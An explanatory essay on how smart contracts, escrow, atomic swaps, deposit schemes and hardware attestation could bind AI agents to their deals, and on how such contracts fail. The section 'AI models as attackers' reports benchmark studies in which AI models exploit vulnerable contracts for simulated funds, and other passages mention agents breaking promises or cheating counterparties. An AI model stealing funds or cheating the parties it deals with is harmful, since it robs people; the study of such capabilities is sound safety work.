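# Smart contracts, escrow and hardware attestation as binding commitments for AI agents

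## Why would AI agents want promises that a machine enforces?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or company by placing orders, sending documents, making payments and hiring other agents. When two agents with different owners deal with each other, each depends on what the other will do next. People can accept this kind of dependence because of contract law and reputation. Software agents can rely on these only partly, so researchers have looked for commitment devices that work without a court. A commitment device prevents someone from breaking a promise, or penalizes them for doing so, in a way others can see beforehand. Two common proposals are a blockchain program that locks up money and releases it by fixed rules, and a chip that can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

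### A trade that fails

Suppose a client agent wants a large dataset cleaned. The job is worth 150 to the client and costs a provider agent 60 in computing and other expenses. They agree on a price of 100. If both keep their promises, the client gains 50 and the provider gains 40, for a total of 90.

Somebody has to go first, though, and whoever goes second can cheat.

| Order of moves | Second mover keeps its word | Second mover cheats | First mover, if cheated |
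|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays first | Provider nets 40 | Provider keeps 100 | Client loses 100 |
| Provider works first | Client nets 50 | Client keeps 150 | Provider loses 60 |

Both agents can read this table in advance. Neither goes first, and both end with nothing.

If the client and provider had to act simultaneously, the same payoffs would form a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) stress in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that better communication cannot produce cooperation in this game, because the players already know everything about it. A conditional commitment can. If the client can bind itself to pay if and only if the cleaned dataset arrives, the provider gets 40 if it delivers and nothing if it doesn't, so it does the work.

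### The power to bind oneself

The standard account of such commitments comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), he describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, needed whenever the bargain leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. His example is a legal privilege of corporations that sounds like a burden: "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A company that no one could sue would find no lender. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling traced the idea to his time in graduate school, when he realized that giving up one's own freedom of action can be a source of strength in bargaining.

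*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) applies the idea to software in two steps. An actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action so that it can't back out, or would lose a lot by doing so. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. Both matter here. A provider agent trained to be scrupulously honest may be certain to do the work, but a client that can't tell it from a swindler still won't pay in advance.

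Promises are harder to believe than threats in one respect. *Credible Commitments*, lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego, explains that someone who makes a threat loses something if it fails to influence the other party, while someone who makes a promise loses something if it succeeds. Once the client has paid, the provider's promise has served its purpose, and keeping it costs the provider 60.

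Dafoe and colleagues separate "soft" commitment devices, which change the incentives (for example, with a penalty for non-delivery), from "hard" ones, which remove the option to cheat. They add that a commitment conditional on what someone else does is usually much more difficult to construct than an unconditional one. The client in the example needs a conditional commitment, because an unconditional promise to pay 100 would give the provider a reason to skip the job.

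### Courts and reputation

According to Schelling, a promise can't be made convincing if a contractor has no assets to pay damages, if there is no "audience" before which to stake a reputation, or if nobody can observe whether the promise was kept. All three conditions can apply to a newly started software agent at once.

The obstacles to taking an agent's breach of contract to court are more often practical than legal. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) overstates the legal gap in making its case for smart contracts. It argues that agents cannot be sued, cannot be made to testify and face no real consequence for breach beyond termination, so a smart contract has to serve as agreement, escrow and court in one. An agent is not generally a legal person, as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) also observes, but the people or companies behind it may still be liable for what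 it does. To sue them, the client has to find out who runs the provider, work out which country's courts have jurisdiction, and spend less on the case than the 100 at stake. Xu's examples of machine commerce involve far smaller sums, such as a tenth of a cent for a single query to a model, for which no lawsuit is worth filing. Arbitration clauses and cancellation periods can unwind a bad deal, but "only at human speed", according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with outsiders.

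Legal threats may also fail to influence the agent itself. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that one can tell a language model about the penalties for breach, but it is unclear how reliably the model will respond. An owner who fears a lawsuit may therefore still deploy an agent that breaks its contracts.

Reputation works better, but only if an agent can't easily abandon its identity. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as a valuable asset that an agent puts up as collateral each time it deals with a stranger. A provider that pockets the 100 and returns an hour later under a new identity loses only the old one, and software makes new identities nearly free. A good record can also mislead, because a hundred faithful deliveries at a price of 1 are weak evidence that a provider will deliver on a job priced at 10,000. Anni Leskelä, writing for the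 Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, observes that most agents would prefer to be honest while stakes are low, whatever they mean to do once stakes are high (Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*).

An old remedy, suggested by Schelling, needs no enforcer. The two sides divide a bargain into small consecutive parts, so that neither ever risks much. Suppose the client buys the dataset in ten pieces, prepaying 10 for each, and each piece costs the provider 6. If the provider cheats on the first piece, it saves 6 but loses a profit of 4 on each of the other nine, or 36 in total, so at first it has good reason to deliver. But it has no future profit to lose by cheating on the last piece. If both agents know which piece is last, the client won't prepay for it. The provider then has nothing to lose by cheating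 on the ninth piece, so the client won't prepay for that one either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Open-ended relationships avoid this problem, but one-off jobs between strangers don't, and many jobs can't usefully be divided because they are worthless until complete.

The other remedy is to link each agent to a human or a company through a registry or intermediary, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. Like a licence plate, the link need not make the owner's name public. If the owner is solvent and within reach of a court, an ordinary contract may then be all the client needs. The case for machine enforcement is strongest when the owner is unknown, abroad or penniless, or when the sum is too small to justify a lawsuit.

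### Why not read the other agent's code?

Agents are software, so in principle the client could inspect the provider and see what it will do after payment. Game theorists have studied this possibility for decades, for example as program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. Leskelä doubts that the idea suits present methods, because developers get capable systems by training very large networks, which are about as opaque to an onlooker as a brain. Hammond and colleagues are more sympathetic to the idea but concede that it has no practical applications yet.

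Leskelä's alternative is to separate the commitment from the agent. A mechanism outside the agent can be simple enough for everyone to see exactly how it works, even if the agent that set it up is opaque. The client then needs to understand only the code that determines where the money goes, perhaps a hundred lines, rather than the provider's billions of parameters.

### Binding assets and binding code

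Such mechanisms are built from a few standard parts. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file with a public formula. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A *digital signature* is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly that message.

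A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and extend in batches called blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so a change to an old entry is immediately detectable. A *wallet key* is a secret that signs payments from an account on that ledger, and whoever has it can spend the money. An agent can generate its own key instantly, without a passport or a bank, which is a large part of why the technology appeals to Xu.

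A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them only according to its rules. *Escrow* is an arrangement that holds money until a stated condition is met, then pays it out or returns it. In the example, the client could combine the two by sending 100 to a smart contract that pays the provider on delivery and refunds the client if a deadline passes. This would prevent the client from keeping both the dataset and the money, and the provider from collecting without doing the work. It depends on the large assumption that the contract can check whether the dataset has arrived and is any good.

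An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine, that is shielded from the computer's owner. The chip can issue an *attestation*, which identifies the program loaded in the enclave by its hash (the *measurement*) and is signed with a key rooted in the hardware. Suppose the provider loads a program that cleans the dataset and releases the result as soon as it detects a payment of 100. The client reads the program's source, computes the hash of that version, and compares it with the measurement in the attestation. If they match, the client knows what the program will do with its payment, even though the provider owns the machine.

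A smart contract binds assets, so it can settle who gets the 100 even if either agent later objects, but it can't make anyone clean a dataset. Hardware attestation binds code. An attested program's behaviour is fixed for as long as it runs, but attestation puts no money at risk if the provider shuts the program down.

### The proposals and their reservations

Much of the research on agents that learn to make contracts does not model how those contracts are enforced. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, model a contract as a change to the rewards in a simulated environment. Any agent can veto a proposed contract, but once the agents sign, the simulation moves reward between them according to the terms. In one illustration, a defector pays the other agent a fine of 1.5 units. Selfish learning agents cooperate well under such contracts, but nobody in the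 simulation can avoid the fine or dispute the facts, and enforcement is free. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calculates which transfers agents should commit to and explicitly leaves open how they would do so, naming legal contracts, smart contracts and program-reading games as options. These results show the value of a perfect enforcer but give no evidence that a real one comes close to perfect.

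In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues named smart contracts and trusted hardware as ways to make contractual commitments without a central authority, including commitments that depend on events in the world. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that assistants could guarantee cooperation on complex deals through smart contracts or zero-knowledge methods, which prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Chan and colleagues, the most concrete of the early proponents, expect software-based commitment devices to be more fruitful in the short term than legal or social ones. They see little need to modify smart contracts for agents, because an agent can write one, deploy it and let its counterpart verify it, as a human would.

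Their main reservation is that many agreements depend on facts that no blockchain records, such as the physical condition of a building, and a smart contract is useless without a reliable digital source for those facts. Leskelä goes further and thinks simple automated devices probably could not represent most interesting contracts. Her post is about complex bargains among far more powerful future systems, so her conclusion may not apply to the sale of a dataset priced at 100. But the trade-off she identifies applies at any scale, because the simplicity that lets a stranger check a device also limits what the device can express. Even when the device is transparent, a clever agent may arrange its surroundings so that it can cheat anyway. Chan and colleagues give a simpler example of the problem, in which the commitment is in the agent's own trained parameters and the user can just switch the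 agent off.

An agent may also misread its user and lock the user's funds into a project the user never wanted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends smart contracts, but it also recommends human approval before irreversible or high-value transactions, and periods in which a party can cancel. Human approval only adds a delay, but a right to cancel can undermine the commitment, because a client that can cancel after delivery can again choose between 150 and 50. Hammond and colleagues see the same tension, noting that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them to machines.

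Hammond and colleagues are the most wary of the group, largely because a device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. They would rather researchers built agent identifiers and reputation systems first, because these favour cooperation over coercion. Agents can easily change names, so this approach depends on identity schemes that most agents would have to adopt.

The newest design, from Ciliberto and colleagues in October 2026, draws on both approaches. The hired agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, whose software both parties check by attestation before signing. The Airlock holds the escrow and lets the agent act only if the agent proves mathematically that the action stays within the agreed terms. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent. The Airlock holds a 300-euro fee and a passport, caps spending at 2,000 euros, releases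 the passport only to the consulate, and pays the fee once the agent proves it has booked three nights and obtained the visa. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back. The parties no longer need to trust the agent, but they do have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. They also have to write down what they want precisely enough for a machine to check, and the Airlock will enforce the contract just as strictly if it is badly drafted.

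## How does a smart contract hold an agent to its word?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and lawyer, proposed smart contracts in the 1990s, before blockchains existed. He compared them to a vending machine, which releases the goods when someone inserts the right coins, so the buyer and the owner need little trust in each other. In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, Szabo (1997) argued that cryptography could protect many relationships from breach by their own parties, as long as someone can write the terms completely as an algorithm. One example in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* is a car sold on credit. The lender keeps an electronic back door into the car's security system, and the buyer's last payment permanently switches it off. In *Smart Contracts*, Szabo said he called these contracts "smart" because they can do far more than paper ones.

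Szabo's examples depend on a machine that neither party can tamper with. Bitcoin, the first widely used blockchain, supports only simple conditions on payments. Ethereum, described in a 2014 white paper by its founders, lets anyone publish a program in a general-purpose language. All the computers that maintain the ledger run the program on the same inputs and compare results, so the code must be deterministic (Engel, Herlihy and Xue, 2021, *Failure is (literally) an Option*). The code and its stored data are public, so an agent can read a contract before relying on it. In the standard model (Herlihy, 2018, *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*), nobody can remove a contract or change its terms after publication, not even its author.

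### One escrow from start to finish

In the earlier dataset trade, the value was 150, the cost was 60 and the price was 100. If the cleaning follows a fixed recipe, and an organisation that both agents trust has already published the hash of the correct result, a program can test whether that result was delivered.

The client first deploys the contract by publishing its code on the blockchain. The code names the provider's account, the price, the agreed hash and a deadline, say noon on Friday. The contract has its own account with no wallet key, so money can leave it only as the code allows. The client then deposits 100. The provider waits until the deposit appears in a block before starting work, because until then the client has committed nothing.

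Before noon on Friday, the provider can send the contract a file. The contract computes the file's hash and pays the provider 100 if the hash matches the agreed one. After the deadline, the client can reclaim the money. A smart contract does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction, so one of the agents has to trigger the payment or refund and pay a small fee.

Under these rules the provider earns nothing by sending a wrong file or no file, so it delivers. The client can predict this, so it makes the deposit, and neither needs to know anything about the other's character.

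Putting a large dataset on a public ledger would be expensive and would let everyone read it. A seller can instead send the buyer an encrypted file privately and use the contract to sell the key, but the buyer then needs assurance that the file is the right one. FairSwap, a protocol by Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust, provides this assurance for goods that a program can check. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, writes that FairSwap guarantees the buyer gets the goods if and only if the seller gets the money. The protocol is cheap to run when both sides follow it, and has a more complex procedure for disputes.

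Recent designs for AI agents use much the same life cycle with a different test of delivery. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for Ethereum, gives each job four states: open, funded, submitted and terminal. Only an evaluator can mark a job as completed, and unfinished jobs expire. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar sequence, in which every step after signing carries the hash of the signed agreement, so neither side can later appeal to a different version. The paper also shows that putting the fee in escrow doesn't protect other money the user gives the agent. In its example, a user pays an agent a $2 fee to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The escrow protects the $2, but the agent must have the $10 before anyone can judge its work.

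### Swapping assets between two blockchains

A contract on one blockchain can't hold coins that exist on another, so a trade between two blockchains needs a contract on each and some way to link them. A Bitcoin forum user called Tier Nolan proposed such a link in 2013, according to *4-Swap* (2025). In Nolan's *atomic swap*, either both transfers happen or neither does. The idea stayed largely theoretical for four years, according to *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025).

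Most atomic swaps use a *hashed timelock contract*, an escrow with two conditions. The hashlock pays the recipient for presenting a secret whose hash equals a published value. The timelock refunds the depositor if the recipient hasn't done so by a deadline.

Suppose Alice has guilders worth 100 on one blockchain and Bob has florins worth 100 on another. The names come from Engel and colleagues. The deadlines below are the defaults from *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps* (Han, Lin and Yu, 2019), and both are counted from the start.

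1. Alice picks a random secret *s* and computes its hash, *h*. She locks her guilders in a contract that pays Bob if he presents *s* within 48 hours and otherwise refunds her. The contract displays *h*, but nobody can work out *s* from it.
2. Bob checks Alice's contract, then locks his florins on the other blockchain under the same *h*. His contract pays Alice if she presents *s* within 24 hours and otherwise refunds him.
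3. Alice presents *s* to Bob's contract and collects the florins. This makes *s* public.
4. Bob copies *s* into Alice's contract and collects the guilders.

If either of them stops before step 3, both get their own coins back. Alice has to lock first because she knows the secret. If Bob locked first, she could take his florins without putting up any guilders.

The deadlines have to differ for a similar reason. If both contracts expired after 48 hours, Alice could collect the florins in the last minute. Bob would learn *s* too late to use it, and Alice would get her guilders back as well. The 24-hour gap gives Bob at least a day to collect, provided nobody bribes the block producers to keep his transaction out. But if his software is down for that day, he loses his florins and gets nothing for them, even if Alice has been honest.

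Herlihy extends the method to longer chains of trades. In his example, Alice pays Bob in a minor cryptocurrency, Bob pays Carol in bitcoin, and Carol transfers the title of her Cadillac to Alice. Let Δ be the time it takes for one party to publish or change a contract and for another to notice. Alice publishes her contract first, then Bob, then Carol, and the contracts expire after 6Δ, 5Δ and 4Δ respectively. Alice reveals the secret to claim the car, Carol uses it to claim the bitcoin, and Bob uses it to claim Alice's coins. Each has at least Δ to make the claim.

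Herlihy also proves which networks of trades can work this way. A chain of transfers must lead from each participant to every other participant. Otherwise, some group transfers assets to outsiders and receives nothing back from them, so its members would do better to trade only among themselves. The proof assumes that every transfer takes place on some blockchain, including the transfer of the car's title.

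The Lightning Network, which carries bitcoin payments without recording each one on the main ledger, still relies on hashed timelock contracts, according to *Probabilistic Atomic Swaps for Bitcoin and Friends* (2026).

### The free option

An atomic swap protects both parties from theft, but it doesn't oblige either of them to trade. Once Bob has locked his florins, only Alice can complete the swap, and she has most of a day to decide. If the florins rise in value from 100 to 105 in that time, she completes the swap and gains the 5 that Bob would have made by keeping them. If they fall to 95, she lets the deadline pass and keeps her guilders, and Bob is left with florins worth 5 less.

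In finance, a right like Alice's is called an American call option, and buyers normally pay for it, but Alice gets hers for free. Using a standard pricing model, Han and colleagues estimate that the option is worth 2% to 3% of the asset's value for cryptocurrencies, compared with about 0.3% for stocks and ordinary currencies, whose prices move less.

Bob also has an option, though a more limited one. After Alice locks her guilders, he can watch the market before deciding whether to lock anything himself. If he doesn't, her coins stay locked until her deadline. *Open problems in cross-chain protocols* (2021) points out that Alice then pays transaction fees both to lock her coins and to recover them.

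*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya, 2020) models both traders as selfish and lets the price move at random. Either trader may withdraw if the price moves far enough, so the same agent can look honest or malicious depending on the market. In the model, requiring both traders to post collateral raises the share of swaps that are completed.

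Engel and colleagues describe a version in which each party first locks a premium, which it forfeits to the other if it backs out. The first party to lock a premium can still be abandoned at that point, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale. Engel and colleagues argue that people will accept this risk when the premium is small, and suggest that 2% of the sum at stake is often about right. For very large trades, the parties can lock increasing amounts in stages. For example, Bob risks 1 coin to protect Alice's 100, and those 100 then protect 1,000 of Bob's. *Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) mentions another proposal, which splits a swap into a sequence of very small ones, much as Schelling recommended for bargains in general.

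### When only the client can judge the work

The escrow and the swap both work because they depend only on whether a file or a secret has the right hash, which a program can check. Most data-cleaning jobs can't be checked this way, because nobody knows the hash of a cleaned dataset before it has been cleaned, and someone has to look at the result to judge it. If only the client can tell whether the work was done, an obvious design is to ask the client and take a deposit from it as security against lying.

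The client locks the price of 100 plus a deposit *d* in the contract. If the client confirms delivery, the contract pays the provider 100 and returns *d*. If the client refuses to confirm, the contract refunds the 100 but burns *d* by sending it to an account that nobody can use. Burning the deposit is meant to deter the client from refusing unless it has a real grievance.

| | Client confirms | Client refuses | Gain from confirming |
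|---|---|---|---|
| Work delivered | 150 − 100 = 50 | 150 − *d* | *d* − 100 |
| Nothing delivered | −100 | −*d* | *d* − 100 |

The client's gain from confirming is the same in both rows, because once it has the dataset, it keeps the benefit of 150 whatever it reports. A selfish client therefore always refuses if *d* is below 100 and always confirms if *d* is above 100.

The provider can predict this. With a deposit of 20, it would spend 60 on the work and get nothing. With a deposit of 120, it would collect 100 without doing the work, compared with a profit of 40 if it did the work. Either way it doesn't clean the dataset, and a client that expects this won't fund the contract. At exactly 100 the client is indifferent and might as well tell the truth, but a one-cent difference in transaction fees would make it always confirm or always refuse.

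More elaborate penalties have the same problem. Let *v* be the value of what the client has received by the time it reports, and let *t*(*m*) be the net payment it gets from the contract after sending message *m*. The client chooses *m* to maximize *v* + *t*(*m*). Its message can't change *v*, so the best message is the same whether or not the provider delivered.

Asking the provider to report as well doesn't solve this. Suppose the contract burns everything it holds if the two reports disagree. The agents may then both tell the truth, but they may also both report a delivery that never happened, because neither gains by changing its report alone. A larger deposit makes disagreement more expensive without favouring the true report over the false one. The provider could also withhold the dataset until the client confirms delivery, but the client would then have to confirm before seeing the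 data, which amounts to paying first.

Some escrows rely on deposits alone. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) analyses one in which the buyer's confirmation releases the price to the buyer and three times the price to the seller. At a price of 100, the buyer gets 100 by confirming and nothing by staying silent, whether or not the goods arrived. A selfish buyer therefore always confirms, and a seller who expects this has no need to deliver. The scheme works only if the seller believes that a cheated buyer would give up its own 100 out of spite. The paper uses Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the contract's logic is correct provided both parties follow the protocol to the end, but it doesn't prove that they have a reason to follow it.

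All this applies to a single deal. A client that wants more work from the same provider has another reason to report honestly, because the provider may turn down future jobs after a false refusal. The problem also comes from the client's power to refuse, not its power to pay. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant asked why the client can't release the funds itself, which would be faster and more private when nobody disputes the work. That would be safe for the provider, because the client would only be giving up its own money.

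### Two deposits and an agreed hash

*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) proposes an escrow for digital goods that takes a deposit from each side and needs no human mediator. The provider publishes a contract with the price and the product's hash, and puts down a deposit, say 20. The client adds the price of 100 and its own deposit of 20. The provider then sends the product privately, signed with its key and encrypted so that only the client can read it.

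If the client accepts the product, the provider gets 100 and both get their deposits back. To complain, the client has to submit the provider's signed message, and the contract computes the hash of the product inside. If that hash doesn't match the agreed one, the client gets its 100 payment and 20 deposit back, and the provider loses its deposit. If it does match, the complaint was false, so the provider is entitled to the 100 and the client loses its deposit.

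This gives the client a reason to respond honestly, which a deposit alone could not do. The client is better off by 20 if it accepts a correct delivery and by 100 if it complains about a wrong file. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that when both parties are selfish, honesty on both sides is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which every choice is the best one available when it comes up. This holds for any deposits above zero, so their size matters much less than the hash.

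The scheme also relies on the hash as outside information. Both parties have to know it before the sale, and the buyer needs some reason to believe that it belongs to a product worth buying. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari write that if the buyer couldn't verify delivery independently, the problem would be much harder, and perhaps impossible, to solve without a trusted third party. They suggest that the method could also sell physical goods in a box with a digital lock, where the buyer pays for the key. But somebody still has to make sure that the goods are in the box before generating the hash.

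Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's proof also has a gap, because the client's moves they list don't include accepting a bad delivery. Suppose the provider sends an unreadable string instead of a signed file. The client then has no evidence to submit, and the contract can't determine which of them produced the string, so a complaint burns the price and both deposits. The client would lose 120 by complaining but only 100 by accepting, so a selfish client accepts, and the provider collects 100 without delivering the file. A safer design would have the provider send a decryption key to the contract, which could check the key's hash before paying, as a hashed timelock contract does. The client would still need proof that the key opens the right file.

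### A judge who is sometimes wrong

For goods and services that no program can check, Schwartzbach adds an arbiter, who steps in only if the parties disagree. A buyer who claims not to have received the goods stakes a wager. The seller can concede, which returns the price and the wager to the buyer, or match the wager and let the arbiter decide. The winner gets the price plus its own wager, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

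Let γ be the probability that the arbiter rules for the wrong side, and let λ be the wager. With a price of 100, an honest seller will fight a false claim if 100(1 − γ) is greater than λγ. A dishonest seller will give up if 100γ is less than λ(1 − γ). Both conditions hold when

100 · γ/(1 − γ) < λ < 100 · (1 − γ)/γ.

If the arbiter is wrong one time in ten, any wager between about 11 and 900 works. If it is wrong four times in ten, only wagers between 67 and 150 work. At five in ten, the arbiter's rulings are no better than chance, and no wager works. Schwartzbach proves that no other schedule of rewards and penalties can raise this limit of one half. A coin toss can replace the arbiter only under a weaker definition of security.

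In theory, even an arbiter who is barely better than chance is enough, but the incentive to be honest becomes very small. With a wager of 100, an arbiter who is wrong 10% of the time makes honesty worth at least 80 more than cheating. If the arbiter is wrong 49% of the time, the guaranteed advantage is only 2, which transaction fees or a small mistake about γ could eliminate.

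## What can stop a smart contract from doing what it was written to do?

The escrow for the cleaned dataset protects both agents only if the code does what its author meant, nobody can replace the code, the people who run the blockchain leave its records alone, and the provider's transaction enters a block before the deadline. Each of these assumptions has failed at least once with tens of millions of dollars at stake. (A contract can also run perfectly on false data, which is a separate problem.)

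### Faulty code

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, and could later withdraw their share. The contract sent the money before it reduced the investor's balance, and in June 2016 an attacker exploited this. On Ethereum, a contract can run its own code when it receives money, and the attacker's contract used this to request another withdrawal. The balance had not yet been reduced, so the DAO paid again. With a balance of 100, three such requests, each made before the previous one finished, would collect 300. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, then worth roughly $50 million to $60 million.

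Every computer on the network had run the code correctly. The code simply differed from what the investors thought they had agreed to.

Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. The usual fix is to reduce the balance before paying, but reentrancy attacks still happen. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) classified 541 attacks on smart contracts between 2020 and 2026 and attributed 9% to reentrancy, 32% to accounting errors and 23% to manipulated prices. The median attacker made $49,000, but a few very large thefts raised the average to $2.1 million.

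### AI models as attackers

Smart contracts are convenient targets for an automated attacker because their code is public and they hold money. In a project for the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) gave ten AI models simulated copies of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. With up to eight attempts per contract, the models together exploited 207 of them and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

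Models may have read about old thefts during training, so the researchers also looked separately at thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Three models broke 56% of these contracts, for up to $4.6 million, although two contracts accounted for 92% of the money. Two models also searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and each found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476 to run, slightly less than the flaws were worth. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

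Searching a contract for flaws cost $1.22 on average. If each contract held $100, an attacker would break even by emptying one in 82. In the study, an attacker's takings depended much more on how much money a contract held than on how complex its code was, so a platform that pools thousands of agents' escrows is a better target than a separate contract for each deal. Separate contracts that use the same code still share its flaws. Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million with one flaw, compared with GPT-5's $1.12 million, because it attacked everywhere the flaw occurred.

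Later tests give conflicting results about how capable the models are. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built from 117 flaws, most of which human auditors had found in public contests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the dataset and reported that at least four flaws rated highly severe can't be exploited in practice.

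In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested five AI agents on 22 real thefts that took place after all the models had been released. None of the 110 attempts produced a profitable attack, even though the best agent in the detection test spotted 65% of the flaws. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from the venture capital firm a16z crypto, reports a similar gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. An agent first solved 10 of 20 cases, but it had looked up the real attackers' transactions. Once the researchers blocked that access, it solved 2, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can't Break The System*. Written guidance raised the score to 70%, but the researchers had derived it from the same 20 cases.

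Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much help the agents got. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents a million coins to start with and the contract's source code, while Peng and colleagues required theirs to gather the data and prepare the funds themselves. Huang and colleagues told their agents which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had. With that help, the best agent, running GPT-5.5, made on average 43.7% of what the real attacker had made, at a cost of $2.39 per case.

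In early 2026, unaided agents found flaws much more often than they profited from them, but that may change. In the Anthropic Fellows study, simulated takings from recent contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over a year, and the zero in Peng and colleagues' test comes from models released by February 2026. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* reports that investigators suspect AI helped in two thefts in April 2026 worth almost $600 million. They base this on the sophistication of the attacks and have no direct proof.

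### Upgrade keys

Developers often split a contract in two so that they can fix mistakes after publishing it. A *proxy* holds the money at a fixed address and passes every request to a second contract, which contains the rules. The proxy also stores the second contract's address, and whoever holds the administrator key can replace that address with the address of a different contract. This can completely change the rules for the money, even though the proxy's own code stays the same.

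Suppose the client had put the 100 for the dataset into a proxy contract and kept the administrator key. The client could wait until the provider had done the work, then switch to rules that refund the client immediately. The provider would lose the 60 it spent, even though the code it had read would have paid it.

Huang and colleagues collected 541 exploited contracts, of which 153 (28%) used proxies. The share may be quite different among contracts that nobody has attacked.

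An upgrade key is also the only way to repair a faulty contract, and a bad repair can do as much damage as the flaw. Huang and colleagues asked agents to fix contracts with proxies, then checked whether each fix stopped the original attack and let ordinary transactions through. GPT-5.5 stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases but passed both tests in only 23.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but almost always by breaking the contract for everybody else, so an escrow repaired that way would never pay the provider.

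A lending platform meant to run for years may need such a key, but an escrow that expires within days doesn't, because the agents can use corrected code for their next deal. If there has to be a key, a compulsory delay makes it much less dangerous, since a change that takes 35 days to come into force can't affect a deal that ends within a week.

### When the people who run the chain intervene

A blockchain's rules are software, and the people who run that software can agree to change it. The DAO's terms kept the thief from withdrawing the stolen ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the software that moved the ether into a contract where investors could reclaim it. Most of the network switched to the new version in July 2016. This kind of incompatible rule change is called a *hard fork*. A minority refused to switch and kept the old ledger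 running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares this with a case from May 2025, when a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, who approve its transactions, froze $162 million by agreeing to ignore anything sent from the thief's accounts, according to a statement quoted in *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* (2025). They then voted on whether to take the money back, with votes weighted by the coins behind each validator. The Sui Foundation, which organised the vote and excluded its own coins from it, reported that 90.9% of the stake was in favour. The resulting upgrade let a designated account act as the thief's two accounts, without the thief's signature, for two transactions specified in advance.

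A much smaller group can intervene on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum. Any nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can change its core contracts immediately. In April 2026, the Council used this power on some of the $292 million that thieves had taken from Kelp DAO. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it upgraded a contract that carries messages from Ethereum, adding a function that could send transactions in somebody else's name. It used the function to move 30,766 ether out of the thief's account, then restored the old code. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the ether was worth over $71 million and that the Council acted with input from law enforcement.

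The Council sent the ether to an address that only a vote of Arbitrum's members could unlock. Unchained reported that on 1 May a federal court in New York barred Arbitrum from moving it. Families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had argued that the ether was North Korean property, because they attributed the theft to that country. Their claims came to more than $877 million. A week later, 90.96% of the votes in Arbitrum's ballot favored releasing the ether for Kelp DAO's recovery, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), but the order still prevented the transfer. Even without the order, the ordinary procedure would have taken about 35 more days, according to Bankless, while the Council had needed only one transaction to move the ether.

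In all three of these rescues, people moved assets without the signature that the system's normal rules required. A commitment on such a chain therefore holds only as long as enough of the people who can do this choose not to interfere with it. The rescues themselves are hard to regret. Several people who replied to Arbitrum's announcement pointed out that a full vote would have been too slow, and that everyone already knew the Council had emergency powers. Another noted that the Council had shown it could impersonate any account that dealt with Arbitrum through Ethereum, and others complained that there were no published rules for when it might do so.

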